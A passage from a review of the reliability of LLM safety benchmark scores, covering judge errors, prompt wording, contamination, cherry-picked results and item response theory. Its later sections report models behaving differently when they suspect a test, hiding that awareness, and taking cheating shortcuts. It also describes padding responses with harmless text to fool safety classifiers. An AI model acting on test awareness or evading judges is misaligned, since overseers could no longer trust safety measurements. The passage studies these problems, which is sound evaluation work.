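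The same reasoning applies to harm categories. If half of the responses in each domain were truly harmful, the FAR.AI judge's error rates would produce measured harm rates of 33% for biology and 44% for cyber. A single correction for both domains would still make biology look safer. Separate corrections would solve this, but at 200 human labels for each combination of system and category, AILuminate's fifteen English systems and twelve categories would need 36,000 labels. For most published rankings, concentrating the labels on the few comparisons that matter for a decision would be more realistic.

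### When the human labels are wrong

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human labellers don't disagree or that some agreed procedure has settled their disagreements. If the labels contain errors, the correction moves the score towards what those labellers would have reported.

Suppose the true unsafe rate is 4% and the judge is perfect, but the human labelers catch only 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones. They label 5.5% of responses unsafe, and about a third of those are really safe. Measured against these labels, the perfect judge appears to have a true positive rate of only 65%. The Rogan-Gladen correction then changes the judge's correct score of 4% to 5.5%.

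Timm and colleagues found that errors in human labels can make a judge look less accurate than it is. Two people labelled 120 of the 600 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, which is usually considered good agreement. Reviewers who saw neither verdict then re-examined all 84 responses on which the judge and the original human label disagreed, and they overturned 18 of the human labels. The judge had seemed to miss all five successful jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 in the sample, but after the review none of the five counted as a success.

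The check improved the labels but also favoured the judge. Reviewing only disagreements can lower the judge's measured error rates but never raise them, because responses that the human and the judge both mislabelled keep their wrong labels. Relabelling a random sample of the agreements as well would show how often both were wrong.

Some disagreements come from the definition of harm, and more careful labeling won't remove them. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a judge's accuracy means little unless researchers have precisely defined success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response with some relevant information and heavy caveats as harmful, even if its instructions wouldn't work. The FAR.AI labelers required specific, usable guidance, so many such responses would have failed to meet their standard. A judge could therefore have quite different error rates under the two definitions,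 and labels collected for one can't correct a score meant to reflect the other.

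## How much does the score depend on which judge is used and how it is instructed?

Judges that apply different definitions of harm will give different scores. Zhang tested how much a score moves when only the wording of the judge's instruction changes, and the definition and the judge model stay the same.

### Twelve wordings of one instruction

Six models answered HarmBench's 400 prompts once each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses under twelve instructions. Every instruction defined a harmful response as one with specific, actionable information that would enable the behavior in the request. Six required the judge to break a response into separate claims and check each one, and the other six required a single overall verdict. Three instructions in each group also gave the judge an expert persona.

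The last column of the table compares only instructions with the same structure and the same choice of persona.

| Model | Lowest unsafe rate | Highest unsafe rate | Largest change from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
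| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |

The phrasing of the instruction affected scores more than its design did. The last column averages 10.8 points, only a little less than the 13.4-point average range across all twelve instructions. One instruction begins "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition", and another begins "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". Most people would treat these as the same instruction, but the judge labelled 21.1% of DeepSeek's responses unsafe under the first and 35.1% under the second. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from this experiment which figure is closer to the truth.

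### What happens to the ranking

To compare the rankings, Zhang used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models and asks whether two rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and exactly reversed rankings a tau of −1. Six models make 15 pairs, so two rankings that disagree about one pair have a tau of $(14-1)/15 = 0.87$. The average tau over all pairs of instructions was 0.89, so two instructions typically disagreed about one pair of models or none.

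DeepSeek was the least safe model under all twelve instructions, and MiniMax was the safest or tied for safest. The models between them changed order. Sonnet looked safer than GLM-5 under nine instructions, less safe under two, and tied with it under one. Kimi and Sonnet changed places under one instruction.

Zhang's own stability figures seem more alarming. When Zhang resampled the 400 prompts 1,000 times, at least two of the twelve instructions produced different orderings of GLM-5 and Sonnet in 83.6% of resamples, of Kimi and Sonnet in 67.9%, of GPT-4.1 and Kimi in 55.8%, and of GPT-4.1 and MiniMax in 51.5%. This is a harsh standard, because one instruction that differs from the other eleven is enough to count. The 51.5% probably comes mostly from a single instruction under which GPT-4.1 and MiniMax both scored 4.2%, so resampling broke the tie more or less at random. Still, the figure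 contradicts Zhang's description of MiniMax's first place as stable, and only DeepSeek's last place is secure.

The gap between two models can also change a lot while the ranking stays stable. GPT-4.1 and Kimi both scored 3.9% under one instruction. Under another, GPT-4.1 scored 5.2% and Kimi 17.7%. Tau barely reflects this change, although it would matter to a buyer choosing between the two.

### How much of this is copyright?

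The instability was very uneven across harm categories:

| Harm category | Average unsafe rate | Range across instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 17.5% | 39.6 points |
| Misinformation | 7.3% | 5.4 points |
| Chemical and biological | 5.5% | 4.3 points |
| Cybercrime | 15.0% | 3.5 points |
| Illegal activities | 3.4% | 3.1 points |
| General harm | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
| Harassment | 0.0% | 0.0 points |

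The average rate of the six models ranged from 5.7% to 17.6% across the instructions, a range of 11.9 points, and copyright accounts for roughly four-fifths of it. Copyright prompts make up a quarter of HarmBench, so a 39.6-point change in their rate moves the overall rate by 9.9 points. The other six categories could have added at most 2.7 points, even if they all peaked under the same instruction. On the 300 prompts in those categories alone, the average could have moved by no more than about 3.5 points.

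This estimate is rough because it assumes that the category rates pool all six models, and because Zhang's tables don't fully agree with each other (the category averages imply an overall rate of 9.4%, but the rates by model average 12.2%). An average over six models can also hide changes in opposite directions, so rankings that exclude copyright might still change. But the headline result is largely about copyright requests, and the definition of harm may be the cause, because "actionable information" is a sensible test for bomb-making instructions but gives a judge little help in deciding whether a few lines of song lyrics are harmful.

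The zero for harassment is weak evidence of robustness, because the models most likely refused. The wording of the judge's instructions can only matter when some responses are borderline, and a stronger attack or a less cautious model would produce more of those. The small ranges for GPT-4.1 and MiniMax should be read with the same caution, because their rates were already low. Cybercrime is much better evidence, because its range was only 3.5 points even though an average unsafe rate of 15% left plenty of room for disagreement.

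### Changing the judge as well

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the judge and one of the six tested models, and the two pairs of models that swapped places most often both include it. Its labels usually ranked it fourth of the six, which is only weak evidence that it didn't favor itself, because we don't know where an unrelated judge would have ranked it under the same instructions.

Zhang also ran a version with three judges, dividing the twelve instructions among Sonnet, MiniMax M2 and GLM-5. Average tau fell to 0.74. GLM-5 and MiniMax were both more lenient than Sonnet had been under the same instructions in the main experiment. GLM-5 labelled 14.2% of responses unsafe, compared with Sonnet's 17.0%, and MiniMax labelled 8.6%, compared with Sonnet's 11.6%. GLM-5 still had the highest rate in the three-judge version, where Sonnet labelled 7.9% unsafe, because GLM-5 had received the four wordings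 that produced the highest rates in the main experiment. Comparisons of judges are easy to misread unless all the judges use the same instructions.

### Apologies, storytelling and length

A judge's verdict can also depend on features of a response that are unrelated to harm. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges from five model families on 2,303 pairs of responses to safety prompts. For each pair, the judges chose the safer response or declared a tie.

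One test compared two responses that gave the same full answer, except that one opened with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. Nine of the 11 judges preferred the version with the apology. For GPT-4 Turbo, the share of verdicts for that version was 97 percentage points higher than the share against it.

That test exaggerates the practical effect, because a slight bias can decide every comparison between near-identical texts. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared responses from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's responses. This raised that model's win rate by as much as 15 points, although it fell by 8 points when Command R was the judge. Fake citations lowered win rates by up to 8 points. Making a response longer without changing its meaning changed win rates by at most 2 points, so length by itself seems to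 be a minor problem. The order of the two responses had the largest effect, up to 29 points, but this problem doesn't arise when a judge labels one response at a time, as it does for an unsafe rate.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) studied judges of that more relevant kind in *Know Thy Judge*. They took 100 responses, half of them harmful by human labels, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a news report and a story. A human annotator relabelled the new versions and agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. Four specialised safety classifiers handled the lists and news reports about as well as the originals, with some exceptions, but their error rates changed on the stories. The last column below applies those error rates to an imaginary model with a true unsafe rate of 20%.

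| Classifier | Harmful responses missed, original and story | Safe responses flagged, original and story | Expected score, original and story |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12%, 36% | 22%, 14% | 35%, 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50%, 70% | 10%, 4% | 18%, 9% |
| WildGuard | 2%, 12% | 12%, 6% | 29%, 22% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4%, 2% | 12%, 18% | 29%, 34% |

Two equally unsafe models could therefore score 11 points apart on the HarmBench classifier because one of them tends to answer in narrative form. On LLaMA Guard 3, the model that favors narrative would look less safe. With only 50 harmful responses, the smaller changes are uncertain. WildGuard's 10-point rise in missed harm represents five responses, too few to reach the usual 5% significance level. The HarmBench classifier's rise represents twelve responses, which is harder to attribute to chance.

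Deliberate deception fools judges far more than a change of style does. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each response, WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on ordinary responses, missed every harmful one. The HarmBench classifier missed no more than before, but adding enough harmless text at the end of a response raised its miss rate from 12% to 94%. There is no reason to expect ordinary models to write like this, but an attacker or a developer who wanted a good score might add such text.

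### Does a judge favor its own family?

Researchers often worry that a judge will be lenient towards its own responses or those of related models. This bias is hard to measure because, as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, the difference between the marks a judge gives itself and those it gives others mixes favoritism with real differences in quality.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favor their own model family by having judges from four families compare the same pairs of responses to general prompts. The Yi judge gave Yi's responses 49.7% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%, so the Yi judge favored its own family by 7.6 points. The Yi judge's score alone would not have revealed this bias, because it was close to an even split. All four families showed a bias of this kind, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points.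 Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated bias by 61%.

Judges can still favor their own answers when asked for yes-or-no verdicts on specific criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found this bias even where a program could check the right answer. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, GPT-5 raised its own score by more than 4 points out of 100 relative to a panel of judges, and the smallest Gemma model raised its own by almost 11. The Llama judges didn't favor their own family, and *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B marked itself down, so we can't assume the direction of the bias for a given judge.

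Hiding the names of the tested models from the judge is an easy precaution. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story constraints, which don't reveal a model's prose style. The models didn't favor their own selections when the author labels were absent, but they gave higher scores to anything labeled as their own, regardless of which model had made it. Real responses do reveal style, so hiding the names may not be enough.

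There is less evidence from safety tests, but it is more reassuring. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark with three judges, found no strong sign that judges were lenient to models from their own families, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests chatbots as mental health counselors, had a Gemini model recheck GPT-4o mini's verdicts on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5. The two judges agreed on about 60% of the responses from each. This is only weak evidence against family bias, since each judge could favor its own family and the two could still agree equally often on both models. A bias of 4 points would hardly matter between DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 in Zhang's experiment, but it could easily reverse the ranking of GLM-5 and Sonnet.

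### Which remedies help?

The simplest remedy is to fix the judge and its instruction and publish both. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, list a fragmented collection of judges among the reasons why safety results are hard to compare. A common judge would solve that part of the problem, but it would also make every score depend on the same arbitrary wording. A benchmark with an unusually strict instruction would be consistent, yet it would make Kimi look much worse relative to GPT-4.1 than another reasonable instruction would. Zhang suggests reporting the range of scores across several wordings, which would reveal this dependence but require more calls to the judge.

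A specialised classifier usually comes with a standard format, which leaves less room to reword its instructions. But it can be worse than a general model at applying a benchmark's own definition of harm, and the results for stories show that it has its own sensitivities.

Most of the evidence suggests that a stricter or more detailed rubric does not make a judge more accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested judge instructions against human grades of 596 responses to HarmBench prompts. Three people marked each response 0 or 1, for a total between 0 and 3. With a plain rubric, GPT-4.1's score differed from the human total by an average of 9.8% of the scale, or about 0.3 of a mark. The error rose to 23.5% when the researchers split the rubric into weighted criteria, and to 43.6% when they used a version elaborated by a language model. The other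 four judges also did best with the plain rubric. It may have done better partly because it used the benchmark's original wording, while each rewrite risked changing what counted as harmful.

A judge's labels may also depend little on the definition of safety it is given. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges with altered safety policies, such as one that classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On a set of 779 prompts in four languages, the changes should have reversed more than 15% of the labels, but the judges reversed only about 5%. The judges were also about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one. When the researchers renamed "safe" and "unsafe" as categories 1 and 2, the judges followed the altered policies more than twice as well, so they were evidently able to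 interpret them.

This seems to conflict with Zhang's finding that trivial rewording can change a score by 20 points. Perhaps safety training makes a judge's verdicts on familiar harms such as self-harm so firm that a new definition barely changes them, while small differences in phrasing can still change its verdicts on copyright. If so, a better rubric would help least with the harms that benchmark designers most want to define precisely.

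Panels of judges are the most popular remedy, and they reduce some biases. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote across five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's panel of three models with opposing biases was less sensitive to irrelevant features than their other panels, but apologies still swayed it. Their panel of five small models agreed with human labels 70% of the time, slightly more than any of its members. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families in a panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes.

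Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much a panel of them can help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven families. It used the same design effect that discounts near-duplicate prompts, but applied it to judges. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not have raised that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

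Judges' errors may be correlated to a different degree on safety judgments. Kohli's comparison is also a little unfair to panels, because identifying the best judge requires human labels. A panel is still a reasonable hedge for an evaluator without those labels, but agreement among its judges is not a measure of accuracy. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

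Disagreement between judges is more informative, because it shows where the definition is unclear. Pombal and colleagues found that dropping the criteria on which judges disagreed most reduced self-preference. Dropping such criteria from a safety benchmark would make its scores steadier but would also change what they measure. In Zhang's experiment, most of the disputed responses would probably be about copyright, so the score without them would be a poor measure of whether a model reproduces protected text.

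## What happens to the score when the prompts are known to developers or recognised by models?

Chance, rewording and judge error would affect a safety score even if nobody had seen the prompts in advance. But anyone can download AdvBench and HarmBench, including the developers whose models are tested on them. Contamination occurs when a model or its developers are exposed to the prompts before the test, and it can happen in three ways. A model can also recognize a test it has never seen, which causes a similar problem.

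| What happens | Effect on the unsafe rate | Effect on rankings |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts appear in pretraining text | Unclear, probably small | Probably small |
| A developer uses the prompts, or close copies, in safety training | Lowers it | Favors developers who do this |
| A developer reports the best of several versions or settings | Lowers it | Favors developers who try more of them |
| The model recognizes that it is taking a test | Usually lowers it, but can raise it | Depends on how each model reacts |

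With knowledge tests, people usually worry about contamination from pretraining, because a model that has read the questions may also have read the answers. A list of harmful requests has no answer key. Web pages that reproduce AdvBench may show either refusals or successful jailbreaks next to the prompts, so training on them could make a model more or less likely to refuse. Estimates of how much contamination inflates knowledge scores therefore can't be applied to safety scores. In safety training, by contrast, the developer supplies the refusal along with the prompt.

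A model trained on a HarmBench prompt may well refuse it every time, so its score on HarmBench's own prompts is still correct. The score is biased as an estimate of the generalized rate, which is the rate over similar prompts that nobody trained on. If every developer trained on the prompts to the same extent, all the rates would fall and the ranking might survive, at least until the rates were too close to zero to rank the models.

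### Do safety prompts turn up in training data?

Little evidence has been published on safety prompt sets. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), a study of how the last stage of pretraining affects later training, searched its own safety training corpus for the prompts of three test sets. It found 2 of AdvBench's 520 prompts, 3 of 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, and 196 of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, 185 of them word for word. BeaverTails is a popular source of safety training data, which probably explains why more of its prompts appeared.

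These counts limit how much exact copies can change a score. Two copied prompts out of 520 can change AdvBench's unsafe rate by at most about 0.4 points. On BeaverTails, a model that fails 20% of unfamiliar prompts and none of the copied ones would score 16.1%, low enough to rank above a slightly safer model that hadn't trained on them. The researchers dropped the overlapping BeaverTails prompts before reporting their results.

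*HARC* (2026), which proposes a way to make refusals more robust, reports a similar check. None of the prompts from four attack test sets appeared in its main safety corpus. The corpus for one comparison method shared topics with the tests but no exact prompts.

Searches for exact copies probably understate the problem. AdvBench's prompts are so repetitive that training on a handful of them also gives a model practice on many of the others. Contamination is also hard to define, since a developer who trains a model to refuse requests for bomb instructions is doing what the public wants. The score becomes misleading when a model learns to refuse the benchmark's phrasing more reliably than other phrasings of the same request. Searches of two research corpora can't show how often that happens in commercial models, because outsiders generally can't search those models' training data.

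### Public prompts against new ones

Another approach is to compare a model's results on public prompts with its results on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) did this for guard classifiers, which screen requests before they reach a chatbot. Their accuracy is not the same measure as a chat model's unsafe rate, but developers train both kinds of model on similar data. Qwen3Guard was 91.0% accurate on 1,300 public prompts but 33.8% accurate on 145 new ones, and fell from first to fifth among the nine classifiers compared.

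Young reports that every classifier did worse on the new prompts. However, by Young's totals, 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A classifier that lets almost everything through would score well on the public set for that reason alone. The last two columns below use Young's totals to estimate accuracy on harmful prompts only. The ranges cover every possible result on the 10 harmless new prompts.

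| Classifier | Public, all | New, all | Public, harmful only | New, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29% to 36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37% to 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46% to 53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19% to 27% |

LlamaGuard's 26-point drop disappears, and so does Granite's much smaller one. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard still lose 40 points or more.

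Even those drops may have nothing to do with contamination, because Young wrote the new prompts to be harder. One public prompt asks for a script that secretly mines cryptocurrency on someone's computer. In one of the new prompts, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database. A classifier that had seen neither prompt would probably catch the first more often, and some people wouldn't call the second harmful at all. Young acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove contamination and could reflect the different kind of prompt.

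### A design that could tell contamination from difficulty

The cleanest way to measure the effect of exposure is to have the same writers produce one pool of prompts to a single brief, then publish a random half and keep the rest secret. The halves are then equally difficult on average, so if a later model is much safer on the published half, exposure is the likely cause. Variants of one seed prompt should stay in the same half. Otherwise, the secret half will contain close copies of public prompts, and the gap between the halves will understate the effect of exposure.

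AILuminate comes close to this design, with a practice set and a hidden set of 12,000 prompts each. For a system with an unsafe rate near 10%, the difference in unsafe rate between the two sets would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so a real difference of 1.1 points would be detectable with 80% power. In a single category of 1,000 prompts, the difference would have to be about 3.8 points. Both detection thresholds assume independent prompts, and near-duplicates would raise them.

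If a prompt set is already public, researchers can write new prompts and measure the difference in difficulty using models that finished training before the set was published. Suppose one such model fails 10% of the public prompts and 18% of the new ones, which makes the new prompts about 8 points harder. If a more recent model fails 4% of the public prompts and 16% of the new ones, its gap is 12 points, and exposure might explain the extra 4. This assumes that, without exposure, the new prompts would be 8 points harder for both models, which is doubtful when their unsafe rates are far apart. The assumption would be more believable if several older models had similar gaps. Psychometricians also use person-fit statistics to flag test-takers whose pattern of right and wrong answers is unusual for their overall score, but an odd pattern can have causes other than prior exposure.

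### Choosing the best of several versions

A developer can get a flattering score without training on a single test prompt. Suppose it has $K$ equally safe versions of a model, tests them all and reports the lowest unsafe rate. If the errors in the scores are independent and roughly normal, the reported rate is on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lowest of } K] = a - m_K\,\sigma,$$

where $a$ is the true unsafe rate, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors, and $m_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 10 versions $m_K$ is about 1.54, and for 27 it is about 2.0.

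Only errors that differ between versions count towards $\sigma$. If the prompt set happens to be easy, every version's score falls together and the developer gains nothing by choosing among them. When any two versions disagree on a share $d$ of the $n$ prompts, $\sigma$ is about $\sqrt{d/2n}$. With a true rate of 10% and 7% disagreement, this gives:

| Prompts | $\sigma$ (points) | Average reported rate, best of 10 | Average reported rate, best of 27 |
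|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.7 | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 1.9 | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 9.1% | 8.8% |

(The normal approximation is rough for 25 prompts.) Selection therefore does the most damage in small categories, where scores are already the least certain.

Reporting only the best of several tests can also easily change a ranking. Suppose two developers have equally safe models, and one reports a single test while the other reports the best of ten. If all eleven scores have independent errors of the same size, each is equally likely to be the lowest, and therefore the best, so the second developer ranks first 10 times in 11. If both reported the best of ten, selection would lower both scores by the same amount on average, and the comparison would be fair again.

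Some of the gain from selection can be real. If the versions' true unsafe rates also vary, with standard deviation $\tau$, the chosen version's score is too low by an average of

$$m_K\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}.$$

With 100 prompts, ten versions and $\tau$ equal to $\sigma$, the score is 2.0 points too low instead of 2.9, and the chosen version is about 2.0 points safer than the average version. Releasing the best of ten versions is sensible, but the developer shouldn't publish the score it used to choose that version. Retesting the version on new prompts would remove the bias, whereas retesting it on the same prompts would remove only the luck in its responses, because the version might still happen to suit those prompts.

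Developers who run a public benchmark themselves can also choose the settings. In Zhang's experiment, changing only the judge instruction shifted one model's unsafe rate by more than 20 points. A developer could therefore publish the lowest figure and still describe its method truthfully.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated a developer who submitted ten variants and reported the best score. This inflated the score by 0.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging over eight wordings of the prompt reduced the developer's advantage by 12%, while using three judges reduced it by 30%. Combining five wordings with three judges reduced it by 46%. Adding judges helped more because differences between them accounted for 73% of the error that a developer could exploit.

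The simulation took its error sizes from ratings of political ideology, so the 0.26 and the relative importance of judges may not apply to safety scores. A developer also has no control over the judge's share when the organization running the benchmark chooses the judge, as MLCommons does.

Selection of this kind has happened on at least one leaderboard. Messing reports that Singh and colleagues documented in 2025 that Meta had tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the highest-scoring one. By the multipliers above, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 30% more from luck than the best of ten (Messing estimates roughly 40%). Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, so luck probably explains only part of the winner's lead.

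Chatbot Arena measures which responses people prefer, not safety, so the case isn't evidence that any published unsafe rate is too low. It does show that developers can select a favourable score even when they can't know the prompts in advance, because Chatbot Arena's prompts come from its visitors. A safety benchmark with hidden prompts has the same weakness if developers can submit as many versions as they like and publish the score of only one.

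### Hidden and refreshed prompts

Hiding the prompts works much better against developers training on them, but the protection is incomplete because a developer who hosts its own model receives every prompt the evaluator sends. MLCommons has agreements with providers to let its test prompts through, since thousands of harmful requests would otherwise trigger their abuse detection. A provider can therefore know when a test is under way, and the secrecy of the prompts depends partly on the provider not keeping them for training.

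Benchmarks can also replace their prompts from time to time. MLCommons has reserve prompts for AILuminate and is building a system during 2026 to decide when to use them. The system will look for prompts that no longer distinguish between models, scores that have reached the ceiling, and prompts whose results have become correlated. After each change, it will check whether the whole set is balanced across harm categories, difficulty levels and kinds of language, and contributors will then write prompts to fill any gaps.

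MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a framework that rates benchmarks on 57 ways they can fail. Among 26 AI benchmarks, the median longevity score was 5 out of 100, and AILuminate scored 75. The longevity score reflects how well a benchmark is protected, so a low score doesn't prove contamination. MLCommons expects AILuminate to degrade too, but more slowly.

Replacing prompts makes scores from different years no longer directly comparable. Suppose a model fails 50 of the 1,000 prompts in a category, and the evaluator retires 300 prompts that no model fails any more. If the replacements are as difficult as the remaining 700, the same model will fail about 71 of the new 1,000, and its unsafe rate will rise from 5% to 7.1% although the model hasn't changed.

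The simplest way to compare models across years is to run last year's models on this year's prompts. This works for open models, but developers eventually withdraw commercial ones. Another option is to keep some prompts from year to year and measure change on those. If two models' results differ on 7% of the shared prompts, the standard error of the change is 0.8 points with 1,000 shared prompts but 2.6 points with 100. Developers have also had the longest to learn the shared prompts, so an apparent improvement on them may be due to contamination.

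AILuminate's grades are partly protected from changes in prompt difficulty because they depend on the ratio of a model's rate to a reference system's rate. In the example, a reference system with a rate of 10% on the old prompts would have a rate of about 14.3% on the new ones, so the model's ratio would stay at 0.5. This only works if MLCommons tests the same reference system on both sets and the new prompts raise every model's rate by the same factor. The ratio doesn't help with the top grade, which has an absolute limit that becomes harder to meet as the prompts become harder.

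### When a model suspects a test

A model may recognize a test even if the prompts are new. Harmful requests in benchmarks tend to be blunt and lack the context a real user would provide, so they could be easy to spot.

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, measured how much a model's refusal rate changes when it believes it is being tested. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in English and five Indian languages. Each prompt followed either a plain introduction or the same introduction with a note about monitoring. The table shows how many percentage points each note added to the refusal rate, averaged over models and languages.

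| Note | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| This is a formal AI safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |
| The same information as a configuration tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| An AI safety team reviews the responses | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| The company logs responses to improve its service | +2.5 | +0.4 |

The first note raised refusals of harmful prompts for every model in every language. In English, it raised refusals by 10.6 points for harmful prompts and 1.1 points for harmless ones.

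The experiment resembles a benchmark in using one prompt and one response, but the models didn't have to detect anything. The notes may also have reminded the models to be careful. The note that mentioned a safety team raised refusals even though it didn't contain the word "test". But if the models already suspected a test when they saw the plain introduction, the true effect of recognition would be larger than the effect in the table.

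If recognition lowers the unsafe rate by 10.6 points wherever it occurs, a model that recognizes 10% of the prompts will look about 1 point safer than it is, and one that recognizes 60% will look about 6 points safer. Two equally safe models could therefore score about 5 points apart. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly as much as American models within a few months. If so, the scores of older and newer models in the same ranking may be biased by quite different amounts.

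Models also differ in how they react to recognizing a test. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found the internal activity associated with test awareness in several open reasoning models and increased or decreased it. This changed the models' safety behavior considerably, and the effect differed between models. A model may even comply more readily with harmful requests in a test if it concludes that nobody could get hurt, in which case its measured unsafe rate will be too high.

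Evidence from agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, is just as mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially. It is much easier to guess the purpose of a blunt harmful prompt than of a long office task, so these models might still change their behaviour on an ordinary prompt set.

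peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line about benchmarking to a task that tempted models to cheat. The share of attempts in which the model took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the added line doubled the gap between two successive versions of the same model from 23 points to 46.

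In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), on whether monitors can still catch misbehaving agents. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the newest models, considered whether it was being evaluated.

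The 96% figure has limited bearing on single-turn prompt sets. The institute's report is about agents on long tasks, which offer many more clues than a single question and more time to think about them. A model can also consider whether a situation is a test without deciding that it is one, and neither necessarily changes what it does. The figure makes it more plausible that models recognise ordinary safety prompts, but it can't be used to correct an unsafe rate. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.2, which found test awareness in 43% of audit transcripts but give little indication of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

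Evaluators can't solve the problem by discarding responses that mention a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. A better check would be to rewrite each request as a real user might send it, keeping the harmful intent and adding some ordinary context, and then compare each model's unsafe rates on the two versions. The added context could make a request seem more legitimate, so people would need to confirm that both versions still ask for the same thing.

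## What does item response theory show about safety prompts?

An unsafe rate weights every prompt equally, even though some prompts reveal much more about a model than others. A request that every model refuses, for example, doesn't help rank the models by safety. Item response theory (IRT), which testing organizations use for human exams such as the GRE, jointly estimates how informative each question is and the ability of each test-taker.

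### The two-parameter model

Most of the IRT work on safety prompts uses the two-parameter logistic model, in which the probability of a safe response is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, its tendency to give responses that the judge labels safe. The prompt's difficulty, $b$, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. The prompt's discrimination, $a$, determines how steeply that chance rises as ability passes $b$. Ability has no natural unit, so researchers usually scale it to have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.

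On a prompt with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of −1 responds safely 12% of the time and a model with an ability of 1 does so 88% of the time. If the discrimination is 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%, so a single response is much weaker evidence of which model gave it.

The data are a table of safe and unsafe labels, with one row per model and one column per prompt. Software then searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those labels most probable.

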